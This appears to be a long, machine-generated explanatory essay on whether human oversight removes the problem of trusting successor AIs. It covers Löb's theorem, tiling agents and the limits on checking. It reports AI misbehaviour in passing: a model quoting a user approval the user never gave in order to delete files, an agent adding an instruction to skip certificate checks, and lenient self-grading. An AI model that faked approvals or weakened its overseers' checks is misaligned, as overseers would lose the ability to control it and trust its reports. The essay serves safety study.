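# Does human oversight remove the problem of trusting successor AIs, or move it to the overseers?

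## What it means to trust a successor, and what human checks are supposed to do

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their existing models to help build and test the next ones. Suppose a team at one of these companies has to decide whether to release its fifth model. The test results look good, but model 4 wrote some of the tests and graded a large share of the answers, because there were far more transcripts than people could read. How much the team should trust these results depends on how far it can rely on model 4. The team relies on model 4 partly because of earlier test results, which model 3 helped to prepare.

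In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model) that its evaluation process "increasingly relies on our models". Under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix faults. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could influence the measurement of its own abilities. It judged the risk small in this case, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous aims in Opus 4.6. People still made the final decision. Specialist teams reported on what the model could do, another team criticised the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided which safeguards the release required.

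Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released that September, describes older models helping to evaluate it. Claude Opus 4.8 rated training transcripts for signs that the new model was thinking about how a grader would score it. Claude Mythos 5 compared a near-final draft of the company's alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions, and wrote a short review that called the draft accurate and "unusually candid" but listed some omissions. Anthropic treated this review as an experimental, additional source of assurance. Its experts also read hundreds of transcripts themselves, from an investigation that generated tens of thousands.

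An AI that builds or becomes a more capable system needs some reason to trust the result, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks the most direct way of proving that this trust is justified. A natural response is to let people decide whether to trust the new system. On one view, this only moves the problem to the people, because they and their tools form a system that changes over time and has to trust its own next state just as the AI did. On the opposing view, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has defended, human judgement rests on evidence and never needed a formal proof of its own reliability.

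### Successors and overseers

A successor is the system that acts after a change. It may be a new AI model, a modified version of the same AI, or the same agent later in time. This breadth matters in practice because the self-modifying systems surveyed in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) can make lasting changes to their prompts, memories and tools, as well as to the model itself.

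In one experiment they describe, Roesner and Kohno used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits a second agent and can also edit its own editing procedure. Some of the test tasks involved self-signed certificates, which are website credentials that no outside authority vouches for. The editing agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had not seen before, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tests. A company that checked only when it released a new model could easily miss a change like that.

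The overseer includes both the people who decide whether to approve a successor and the tools they use to decide. In the opening case, these are the release team, its testing software and model 4. The definition includes tools because they can have biases that affect the decision. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. A team that used it to grade the next Claude model might unknowingly adopt some of that leniency.

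### Trust as having no wish to change something

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust narrowly enough to prove theorems about it. The definition applies to agent-moments, which are agents at the instant of a single decision. One agent-moment, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, when the trustor would not prefer to modify the trustee, given the chance.

The definition needs a stated set of possible modifications. If model 4 could edit only how model 5 formats its answers, and preferred to make none of those edits, it would trust model 5 with respect to that set. If the set also included an edit that deletes model 5's rule to stop when a person tells it to, and model 4 preferred to make that edit, it would not trust model 5 with respect to the larger set, even though model 5 had not changed.

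Trust in this sense is a fact about the trustor's preferences, so it can be misplaced. A trustor may leave the trustee alone because it has misjudged the trustee. The definition is also stricter than the standard companies apply to a release. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some of the practice tasks rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. The company removed those tasks from future training runs and released the model. If a fix to the model had had no downside, the company would presumably have made one, so by this definition it did not fully trust the model, though it judged it good enough to release.

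Trust is closely related to tiling, the property that theorists most want. A property tiles if agents that have it do not want to remove it from their later selves or successors, so it repeats over time as a tile pattern repeats across a surface. If model 4 asks permission before it deletes files and would keep that habit in model 5, and model 5 would keep it in model 6, the habit tiles. Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property will usually tile in isolation. An argument that model 5 will keep the habit depends on other facts about model 5, such as its ability to foresee what an edit to itself would do. Those facts must persist too, or the argument will fail one generation later. They therefore study whole agent designs, and they have proved some simple tiling theorems for agents that reason with probabilities.

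Nothing in the definition requires the trustor and the trustee to be the same kind of thing, and Demski and colleagues list four pairings that matter for AI safety:

- AI to AI, which asks whether a system will preserve its safety properties as it changes itself.
- Agent to agent, which serves as a general test of rationality. A decision theory that recommends switching to a different decision theory is in some sense inconsistent.
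- Human to AI, which asks when people can justifiably trust decisions that an AI makes. This is a version of the AI alignment problem, and they suggest it may be even more important than the AI-to-AI question.
- AI to human, which concerns corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. The AI trusts people, in the defined sense, when it has no wish to interfere with what they choose, even if they choose to modify it.

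A release team reviewing model 5 is an example of the human-to-AI pairing. The dispute about oversight depends on the relation between an overseer today and the same overseer a year from now, with newer tools. The list covers that relation only under its general agent-to-agent entry.

### Why prediction will not do

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why people cannot work out and approve in advance everything that the successors they most want to build will do, though this would be the most reassuring way to trust them. The paper calls the general problem robust delegation, in which an initial agent wants to make a more intelligent successor that will reliably pursue the initial agent's goals. The initial agent has all the power in the sense that it decides what the successor will be, but in another sense the successor has all the power because it is so much more intelligent.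 Demski and Garrabrant apply this description to a human building an AI, an agent that wants to rely on its own future selves, and an AI building something smarter than itself. They compare the problem to royal succession and to an organisation trying not to lose sight of its purpose over the years.

Trusting a successor is difficult partly because the initial agent may not understand its own goals well enough to write them out, and would then have no complete specification to check the successor against. The other difficulty is that the agent cannot foresee everything its successor will do, because a successor is worth having for what it will learn that its maker does not know and for skills its maker lacks. Similarly, a chess player who could foresee every move of a stronger player would already be playing at that player's level.

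So the trustor has to reason about a more capable agent whose particular actions it cannot predict. This is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route beforehand but not each step, and relies on their future self to handle the details. The driver needs some general reason to think that their future self will cope and will still want to get there.

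Standard decision theory has trouble expressing this kind of trust because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows that its future self will choose rationally, it also knows exactly what that self will choose, so it never has to trust a choice it can't predict. Simply assuming that the future self will do well does not help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents who trust their later selves without reason will put a task off forever, because they can always count on doing it later.

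The same gap appears in ordinary engineering. Before the Mythos 5.1 training run, Anthropic used older, less capable models to test its practice tasks for loopholes, and they missed tricks that the new model later used. The company has since found that weaker models catch more tricks when it gives them much more computing time and better instructions. That narrows the gap, but it doesn't produce a complete list of what the stronger model might try.

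### The human-check proposal

If it is hard for an AI to justify trusting a smarter successor, perhaps it should not have to. In the simplest version of the human-check proposal, people, not the AI itself, approve each AI's successor, so no AI needs a theory of why it should trust itself.

In the opening case, model 4 could write code for model 5, test it, and recommend its release, but the process would then stop until people had reviewed the evidence and agreed. If they agreed, model 5 could start helping with model 6, and the process would stop again at the same point. The decision would depend on whether people could justifiably trust model 5, and model 4's own trust in it would carry no authority.

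A well-known version dates from March 2024, when researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself, or to create new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists among the signatories the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Because the statement requires "assistance" as well as approval, people would have to take part in the work and could also veto it.

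More recent proposals specify when the check should happen. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) addresses the fact that a developer can use a new model internally well before releasing it to the public. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait might start at ten days and rise to ninety. Training could continue in the meantime, and the auditor could end the wait early for a named version in an emergency. The delay would therefore come just before the model starts helping with the company's work, which may include building its successor.

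All these versions assume that the approval really comes from people. While monitoring the use of Fable 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found a case where a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model met this requirement by quoting an approval the user had never written. Workarounds of this kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and the company interpreted them as attempts to finish the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal. Pu and colleagues accept that human approval may remain part of a self-improving process, but they warn that a system able to revise its own improvement procedure might also alter the auditing and rollback that its reviewers depend on. People would then have to approve changes to the checks as carefully as they approve changes to the model.

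The human-check proposal also requires people to have empirical trust in each new model, which is confidence that rests on the model's record and on tests, and that people can revise when the record changes. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. The proposal doesn't require anyone to have formal self-trust, which is a reasoner's proof, within its own rules, that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof for any consistent reasoner that meets some standard conditions.

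## Why a reasoner cannot prove itself sound

A formal theory consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof by comparing symbols. The usual example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers and how to add and multiply them.

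A correct derivation can still reach a false conclusion if one of the axioms is false. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Consistency is a weaker property, which requires only that the theory never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. For example, suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA). Mathematicians are confident that this axiom is false, so the enlarged theory is unsound. It is still consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot disprove the new axiom.

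A theory T about numbers can make statements about its own proofs because the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to code every sentence and every proof as a number. "T proves P" then becomes the claim, written Prov(P), that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. To prove its own soundness, T would have to prove "if Prov(P), then P" for every sentence P.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if a theory T is at least as strong as PA and proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T already proves P. So T can prove that its proofs of P are reliable only when it can also prove P.

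The derivation uses three facts about provability in such theories. First, whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in T. Second, T proves that if P and "if P, then Q" are both provable, then Q is provable. Third, T proves "if Prov(P), then Prov(Prov(P))". Now suppose T proves "if Prov(P), then P".

1. Gödel's coding makes self-reference possible, so there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P".
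2. T therefore proves "if L, then (if Prov(L), then P)". The first two facts turn this into a proof that if Prov(L) and Prov(Prov(L)) both hold, then Prov(P) holds.
3. By the third fact, Prov(L) already gives Prov(Prov(L)). So T proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(P)".
4. The supposition leads from Prov(P) to P, so T proves "if Prov(L), then P".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. Since T proves L, it also proves Prov(L).
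7. Putting Prov(L) into the sentence from step 4 gives a proof of P.

If P is the sentence 0 = 1, then "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The obstacle for an AI that builds a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. Suppose model 4 is such an agent, its goal is for nobody to lose a file, and it reasons in a theory T. It is deciding whether to switch on model 5, which has the same goal, theory and rule about acting only on proofs.

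Model 4 cannot list model 5's future actions, but it can establish that model 5 will take an action only if T proves that the action loses no files. To conclude that no files will be lost, model 4 must also prove that whatever T proves about these actions is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a given action only if T already proves that the action loses no files. Model 5 could wipe the disk, and if T is sound, it will never prove that wiping the disk loses no files. Model 4 therefore cannot rule out that model 5 will find a "proof" that wiping the disk is fine, so it cannot switch on a successor whose standards are identical to its own. For the same reason, it cannot rely on its own later reasoning.

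This problem doesn't arise for proofs that model 4 can inspect. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence, the machine cannot act on the report alone, but it can fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already predict the result. This doesn't help with a successor, because model 4 must decide whether to trust model 5 before model 5 has proved anything.

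In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), which announced the paper, Yudkowsky defended requiring proof, although engineers normally rely on tests. The concern is that an AI might modify itself many times, with a separate chance of disaster each time. If each of 100 changes carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. A chain of proofs does not accumulate risk like this if its axioms are true. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the model was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and compared it to describing how a computer with unlimited power would play perfect chess. Such a description doesn't produce a working chess program, but someone who can't give it is probably confused about the game.

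A critic responded to the announcement by arguing that advanced AI could have so many possible designs that work on any single one would probably prove irrelevant. The reply was that even a wrong formal model lets people state exactly what it fails to do. That seems a fair defence of the research, but it also means that the obstacle applies directly only to agents that require proofs.

### The descending chain

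One way for model 4 to get the missing step is to use a stronger theory than its successor. Start with PA and add the assumption that everything PA proves is true. Then add a second layer, the assumption that everything this enlarged theory proves is true, and a third layer in the same way. The models can then proceed as follows:

- Model 4 uses PA plus three layers. Its third layer guarantees everything that PA plus two layers can prove, so it can approve a model 5 that uses PA plus two.
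- Model 5 can approve a model 6 that uses PA plus one layer.
- Model 6 can approve a model 7 that uses PA alone.
- Model 7 has no extra assumption to rely on. It cannot approve a model 8 that uses PA, and the chain stops.

Starting with a million layers would only postpone the end by about a million generations. Each successor would also have to reason in a weaker theory than its maker, which fits poorly with the goal of building better successors.

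For some goals, the layers can be weaker assumptions. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) describes work with Paul Christiano on goals such as "do not destroy the world", where a computation can check whether the goal still holds at any given moment. If a claim that such a goal will always hold is false, it fails at some particular moment, and PA can verify the failure by calculation. A theory that proved the false claim could therefore also prove its opposite, and would be inconsistent. For these goals, then, assuming that the successor's theory is consistent is enough. But the chain of PA plus three layers of consistency assumptions still ends after the same number of steps.

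Two agents cannot avoid the limit by approving each other. Suppose model 4's theory proves that model 5's is consistent, and model 5's theory proves the same of model 4's. Model 4 could then reason that if its own theory contained a contradiction, model 5's theory would prove that the contradiction exists. Model 5's theory would then be inconsistent, because it also proves that model 4's theory is consistent. Since model 4 has proved that model 5's theory is consistent, it could conclude that its own theory is consistent too, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, note that the same reasoning rules out larger circles of theories.

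### Assuming trust, or never running out of it

A blunter solution is to give agents an axiom that their future selves are trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, tried this with an axiom covering any future version that uses the same proof system. They found the axiom too powerful, because it could justify plainly terrible decisions. When they based their agents on a standard theory without the axiom, their safety proof failed.

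The terrible decisions come from the procrastination paradox. Imagine an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a button at some point. On Monday it considers waiting. It knows that on Tuesday it will take an action only if it can prove that the action leads to somebody pressing the button, and by the axiom, whatever it proves on Tuesday is true. So on Monday it can prove that waiting leads to somebody pressing the button, and it waits. The same proof is available on Tuesday and every later day, so the agent keeps waiting and nobody ever presses the button.

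Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound, instead of a single theory that trusts itself. They showed that an endless line of agents could use these theories in turn, with each agent approving its successor. But Fallenstein points out that the theories, though consistent, are unsound, so an agent that used them could act on a false guarantee.

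Fallenstein's replacement sequence is sound. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can serve as a foundation for almost all of mathematics. Theory 7 in the sequence is PA plus the axiom "if the number 7 does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory 8 is consistent". PA can decode 7 and prove that it codes no such proof, so theory 7 proves theory 8 consistent. Theory 8 proves theory 9 consistent in the same way, by checking the number 8. If ZFC is consistent, every check succeeds and the sequence never ends.

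To show that theory 0 is consistent, first suppose that ZFC contains a contradiction and that 1,000 is the first number that codes one. Then the extra axiom of theory 1,000 has no effect, so that theory is equivalent to PA. Theory 999 is equivalent to PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, theory 998 adds a second such layer, and so on back to theory 0. ZFC can prove that PA with any finite number of these layers is consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, theory 0 is consistent, or equivalently that if theory 0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If theory 0 did contain a contradiction, ZFC could prove that it did, and would thereby prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So theory 0 is consistent as long as ZFC is, and the consistency of the rest of the sequence follows.

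The agents also stop getting meaningfully weaker. Each theory lacks at least one theorem that its predecessor has, but Fallenstein shows that beyond some point they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength. However, the guarantees cover only goals that require something never to happen. Trusting them also requires accepting that ZFC is consistent, and PA cannot prove that every check in the sequence will succeed.

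Łełyk and Walsh call a theory 2-consistent if it is compatible with every true statement of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that...", where the rest of the statement can be checked by computation. Equivalently, such a theory never proves a false statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z...". A goal such as "for every fault, there is a time after which it never comes back" has this second form. Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov earlier proved that no computer program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Endless sequences do exist for plain consistency and for the level between it and 2-consistency.

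Every sound theory is 2-consistent, and a proof that the next theory is sound includes a proof that it is 2-consistent. So no program can list an endless sequence of sound theories that each prove the next one sound. A cleverer construction of the same kind therefore could not repair the flaw in the 2013 sequence.

### Agents that keep the same theory

In some situations, agents that all use PA can rely on one another without extra layers. One example is a game in which a line of agents take turns, and each can continue, quit or explode. Quitting earns nothing, exploding loses 10, and continuing earns half what the previous agent earned by continuing and passes the turn on. Each agent goes through a list of claims about what its actions would earn, and acts on the first one it can prove.

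Suppose the next agent's list begins with the false claim that the loss from exploding would be less than 10. If PA is consistent, that agent will never prove the claim and will not explode. But the current agent can't prove that the next one won't explode, because an inconsistent PA would prove anything, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. The current agent therefore quits, although continuing would have been safe.

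The outcome changes if every agent's list begins with a modest claim about continuing. The agents can then prove that if PA proves everyone will continue, then everyone will continue. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that everyone will continue, and they do. The same theorem that blocked trust before now produces it. But this result depends on the order in which the agents consider their claims, so it is a fragile basis for safety.

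Weaver's more general approach lets an agent endorse its own proofs in a weaker sense than calling them true. Weaver calls a sentence assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, and adds a symbol for "is assertible" to an arithmetical theory, along with axioms for it, including one stating that the theory's main axioms are assertible. The enlarged theory can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, because each step of a proof preserves assertibility. Weaver also changes the rule for acting, so that if a proof of a sentence would permit an action, a proof that the sentence is assertible permits it too. The machine with the theorem-proving assistant can then act on the assistant's report without checking every line.

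The theory has no axiom that lets one infer P from "P is assertible". Adding one would produce a contradiction through a variant of the liar paradox, using a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible". Because of the same sentence, Weaver also has to give up, for statements about assertibility, the rule of ordinary logic that either a statement or its negation always holds.

A more serious weakness of the approach as a safety check is that its endorsement depends entirely on the underlying theory. Weaver proves that if that theory is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic comes out as assertible. But if the starting theory is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory still proves that all its theorems are assertible, and it also proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, an agent that followed Weaver's rule could then justify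 any action.

Weaver found it harder to justify a successor that acts independently, because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the successor might make. One way to avoid this problem is to let the second agent only prove theorems, or to limit which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. For successors that do act, Weaver has each agent prove that its action leads to the goal at a certain depth of assertibility, where depth two means "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". Each successor works at a depth one less than its predecessor. With ordinary numbers, this would again be a descending chain that eventually reaches zero. Weaver instead uses an endless series of constants without definite values, each required to be greater than the next. Any finite number of these requirements can be satisfied together, so the whole series is consistent, and no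 agent in it ever reaches zero.

All of Weaver's agents can use the same theory, an advantage over the descending chain. But model 4 can conclude about model 5 only that success is assertible to some unspecified depth, and the theory offers no general way to infer success itself from that. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem, as usually posed, has a standard solution.

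### The dispute over whether the obstacle is real

The online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that these constructions solve a problem that does not exist. Soundness concerns the relation between a theory's symbols and the world, and manipulating symbols cannot guarantee it. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling will reach false conclusions about real games however carefully it reasons, and this does not depend on Löb's theorem. On this view, any agent that acts on its reasoning already believes that its logic fits the world. The agent holds this belief outside the logic and without certainty, tests it against experience and revises it when it fails. Once model 4 has such a belief about T, it can accept any proof in T, whoever produced it, and so it can delegate to model 5.

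A critic in the replies objected that this only creates a new system, consisting of T plus the belief that T is sound. Model 4 could then trust agents that reason in T alone, but not agents that share its belief about T, including its own later self. The critic distinguished two beliefs that the essay seemed to conflate. Adding "T is sound" to T is harmless if T is sound, but adding "T, together with this very belief, is sound" gives a theory that proves its own soundness and is therefore inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The critic also asked repeatedly what the agent would do differently because of this belief. If the belief affects the agent's decisions, it belongs in any formal description of the agent, and the theorem applies to that description. Otherwise, it cannot help the agent delegate.

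The essay's author replied that model 4's decision need not depend on model 5's other beliefs, because model 5 only has to supply valid proofs in T. That answer works for a successor that never has to trust another system. But to approve and build model 6, model 5 must believe that T is sound, and model 4 will then be relying on a decision that rests on more than proofs in T. This only adds one layer to the descending chain, so the critic seems right that the difficulty returns one generation later.

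The two sides agreed on the mathematics. The author accepted Löb's theorem but denied that trust should require a proof of soundness, and the critic later conceded having insisted too stubbornly on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. The essay may well be right that agents should test and revise their reasoning, but it describes agents that do not demand proof, so it does not change the result about agents that do.

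### What the theorem does not say

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own soundness, but it gives no reason to think the theory is unsound. PA cannot prove itself consistent, yet ZFC proves that it is, and very few mathematicians doubt it. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including all those that assert its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem no consistent theory of the relevant kind can prove them all. So if an AI that reasoned in such a theory produced a valid proof of its own soundness, its developers would learn that the theory was inconsistent.

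The theorem also applies only under certain conditions. Logicians have built deliberately weak systems of arithmetic that can prove their own consistency, for instance by leaving out the assumption that every number has a successor. The obstacle also does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, a point Demski and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong.

The theorem does not prevent an outsider from assessing a reasoner. A person can test an AI's conclusions against the world, or use a stronger theory to prove the AI's theory sound. Researchers did the latter when they used one theorem prover to verify another, called Milawa. But an outside proof is only as reliable as the theory it uses, and that theory cannot prove its own soundness either if it meets the theorem's conditions.

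## The argument that people and their tools face the same problem

In the human-check proposal, people are the outsiders who assess a reasoner. The release team does stand outside model 5. But it does not stand outside its own testing software or model 4, which help it decide, and both will probably have changed by the time it has to judge model 6. The argument that human checks only move the problem starts from this fact. It has five premises:

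1. People check each new model with tools, because they cannot read everything it produces.
2. Some of those tools are earlier models, or software that earlier models wrote.
3. Approving a model changes the tools for the next check. It may also change the people, who learn from the new model and come to rely on it.
4. Approving a model today is wise only if the later checks are good.
5. Nobody today can list the cases that later checks will have to decide, because later models will do things that today's team cannot foresee.

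If all this is right, the team can approve model 5 wisely only if it has some reason to think its own judgment will be good next year, when it will have different tools and face cases it can't foresee. Model 4 was in much the same position when it had to decide whether to switch on model 5.

Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute. If the company could easily withdraw model 5, or kept it away from all evaluation work, approving it could be wise even if later checks were likely to be poor. But a weaker version of the premise is hard to deny. The more the later checks depend on model 5, and the harder it would be to undo a mistake, the more the team should care how good those checks will be.

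### Where the argument comes from

This numbered version is a reconstruction, and no author seems to have put all five premises together. Anthropic's system cards document that people check models with tools, some of which are earlier models. The closest discussion of the other premises is Fallenstein's *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014), a reply to Christiano.

It considers a plan in which people build a first AI that reasons about as well as they do, and the AI then makes ten or twenty improvements of about 30% each. Ten improvements would make it roughly 13 times as efficient, and twenty about 190 times. Each version would keep running after building its successor, and would watch it for reasoning mistakes and any thought of deceiving its predecessor. If a problem appeared, the successor could be shut down and fixed.

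Fallenstein thought the plan had a good chance of working if the first AI had the right goals, reasoned well and had a design that people understood, but was unsure whether people could know that they had such an AI. They could test it on problems they chose, but they could not directly test whether it would reason well when checking how agents several generations later judged their own successors. Nor could they start a hundred runaway series of self-improvements and count how many went well.

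Fallenstein reports that Yudkowsky at first favoured a simpler test, in which the AI would prove fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians would review the proofs over a month. Fallenstein replied that some faults might never show up in such a test. For example, the AI might adopt a disastrous philosophical idea only very rarely, or only after a smarter successor's reasoning had prompted it.

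People might also fail in strange situations. Fallenstein's reason for trusting them more was that natural selection is good at producing robust creatures, and people have a long record of coping with environments unlike the ones they evolved in. But people built that record with familiar tools. A release team that relies on model 4 to find and summarise its evidence has a record only a few model generations long.

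Fallenstein's worry concerned an AI's later checks. The reconstruction's main addition is to extend it to people's own later checks. Some of Demski's recent work comes close to this. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a mentoring programme for AI safety research, describes a model with two idealised reasoners, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress. The question is when one should trust the other. *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) reports that Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. The earlier work had confined such effects to a special class of self-modifying actions. An approval that changes the approver's tools looks like an ordinary action with such an effect.

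### Three readings of the conclusion

The conclusion is ambiguous, because a "reason to think that it will judge well" could mean a proof, a well-supported estimate, or just an assurance that nobody has tampered with the tools. The argument needs different premises to support each reading.

On the logical reading, Löb's theorem itself applies to the team, which would have to prove by its own rules that whatever its later self concludes is true. The five premises are not enough to show that the theorem applies. The team would also have to reason within a single formal theory, pass the same theory on to its later self, and approve nothing without a proof. Real release teams do none of these things. Christiano, in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, points out that people have no axiom of self-trust.

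The logical reading could apply to a company that let a proof-checking program approve its own replacement. Even then, the company could avoid the problem the way the theorem prover Milawa does. Milawa starts with a small proof-checking program, called a verifier. A user can install a new verifier by proving that it accepts only theorems the old one could have accepted, and can later replace the new verifier in the same way. Fallenstein explained that Löb's theorem does not block this because the code that swaps the verifiers never changes, so no proof has to cover it.

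Fallenstein suggested that a similar "protected metalayer", which only people could modify, might be enough for AIs that help programmers with low-level tasks. For a release team, the equivalent would be a decision procedure that no approval can alter, which would make premise 3 false for the part that matters most. Milawa illustrates the drawback, since a new verifier there may be faster or accept shorter proofs but can never prove a theorem that the original could not. A team that judges ever more capable models will presumably need to find faults that its original procedure could not detect.

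Even for AIs, interest in the logical approach has declined. In a reply under *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to join Demski's work on tiling, the project's lead reports having "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because results about agents that reason with probabilities seem strong enough.

On the **confidence reading**, the team needs justified confidence in its later judgement, which may fall well short of proof. This reading depends on the premises that approvals change the overseer, that later checks matter, and that nobody can foresee the cases. It does not require any of the tools to be an AI. A team that wrote all its tests by hand would still lose staff, forget things and rewrite its software, although tools built from models probably speed up these changes.

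A made-up example shows how much confidence this might take. Suppose the team's current tools would miss 30% of the serious faults in model 6. Model 5, used as a grader instead, would miss 10% of them if it were sound, but 90% if it had a hidden fault. If the chance of a hidden fault is p, model 5 would miss 10% + 80% × p on average, which is less than 30% as long as p is below 25%. A flawed model could do other damage too, so the team would want p to be much lower than that. To judge whether it is, the team needs a good estimate of p, which it can get without proving anything about itself.

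**The corruption reading** says only that the tools may be faulty in practice, perhaps because an earlier model has biased them. It assumes that people rely on tools and that some of those tools come from earlier models. It also needs evidence that a fault in model 4 can affect how it tests model 5. As a mild example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly lenient when it graded transcripts labelled as Claude's. Faulty tools could distort the decision about model 5 even if nobody built a model 6. If approving a model also changes the next set of tools, the fault could spread from one generation to the next.

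The corruption reading is the easiest to test, and the logical reading is the hardest to defend. Löb's theorem is certain, but it does not support a claim about biased graders. Nor does showing that people don't need formal self-trust establish that their tools are reliable.

### Whether people and their tools count as an agent

The idea of an overseer trusting its later self assumes that the overseer has a single, lasting self, but a release team's members come and go, and the team follows no single rule. Any member may be able to stop a release without having a theory of what is wrong.

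The definition of trust in Demski and colleagues depends on what the trustor would prefer to modify, and a group may have no consistent preferences. Suppose three reviewers have to decide what to do about the program that grades their tests:

- Ana would most like to keep it, then to replace it, then to add a second grader.
- Ben would most like to replace it, then to add a second grader, then to keep it.
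- Chloe would most like to add a second grader, then to keep it, then to replace it.

Ana and Chloe prefer keeping the grader to replacing it. Ana and Ben prefer replacing it to adding a second grader, and Ben and Chloe prefer adding a second grader to keeping only the current one. So whichever arrangement the team has, a majority would rather switch to another. If the majority decides what the team prefers, the team can never trust its own process in the defined sense, even if all three reviewers consider every option good enough.

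This is a real problem for theorems that treat people as a single agent, but less of one for the confidence reading, which requires only that somebody decides today and that the outcome depends on what others decide later. The manager who approves model 5 may leave before model 6 arrives, but still has to consider who will take over and what they will have to work with. Similarly, legislators are separate agents from the judges who will interpret their laws, but they would be foolish to ignore how the courts work.

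Veto power helps less than it might seem to. A reviewer can reject a successor without a theory of anyone's later judgement, but so could the proof-seeking model 4. It could not approve a successor with its own standards, however safe that successor was. A team that vetoes everything it cannot vouch for is just as safe as that model but makes no more progress. And next year's veto will protect people only if someone notices a reason to use it.

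### The supervisory tower

Two papers from 2026 prove limits on checking that might seem to show that human oversight does not remove the problem. Both use computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute in principle.

The argument starts from Rice's theorem. For any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as being safe, no checking program can always tell correctly whether a given program has it. If a program that never responds counts as unsafe, a perfect safety checker could be used to tell whether any program M ever finishes. A programmer would write a new program that first runs M and then, if M finishes, behaves safely. The new program would be safe exactly when M finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether M finishes for every M.

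*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this to systems that change themselves. It considers an update rule that gives every program a successor, and gives programs that behave alike successors that behave alike. The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never responds stays unsafe. Under these conditions, no checker can tell, for every program, whether the update will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether a program keeps its status depends only on its behaviour.

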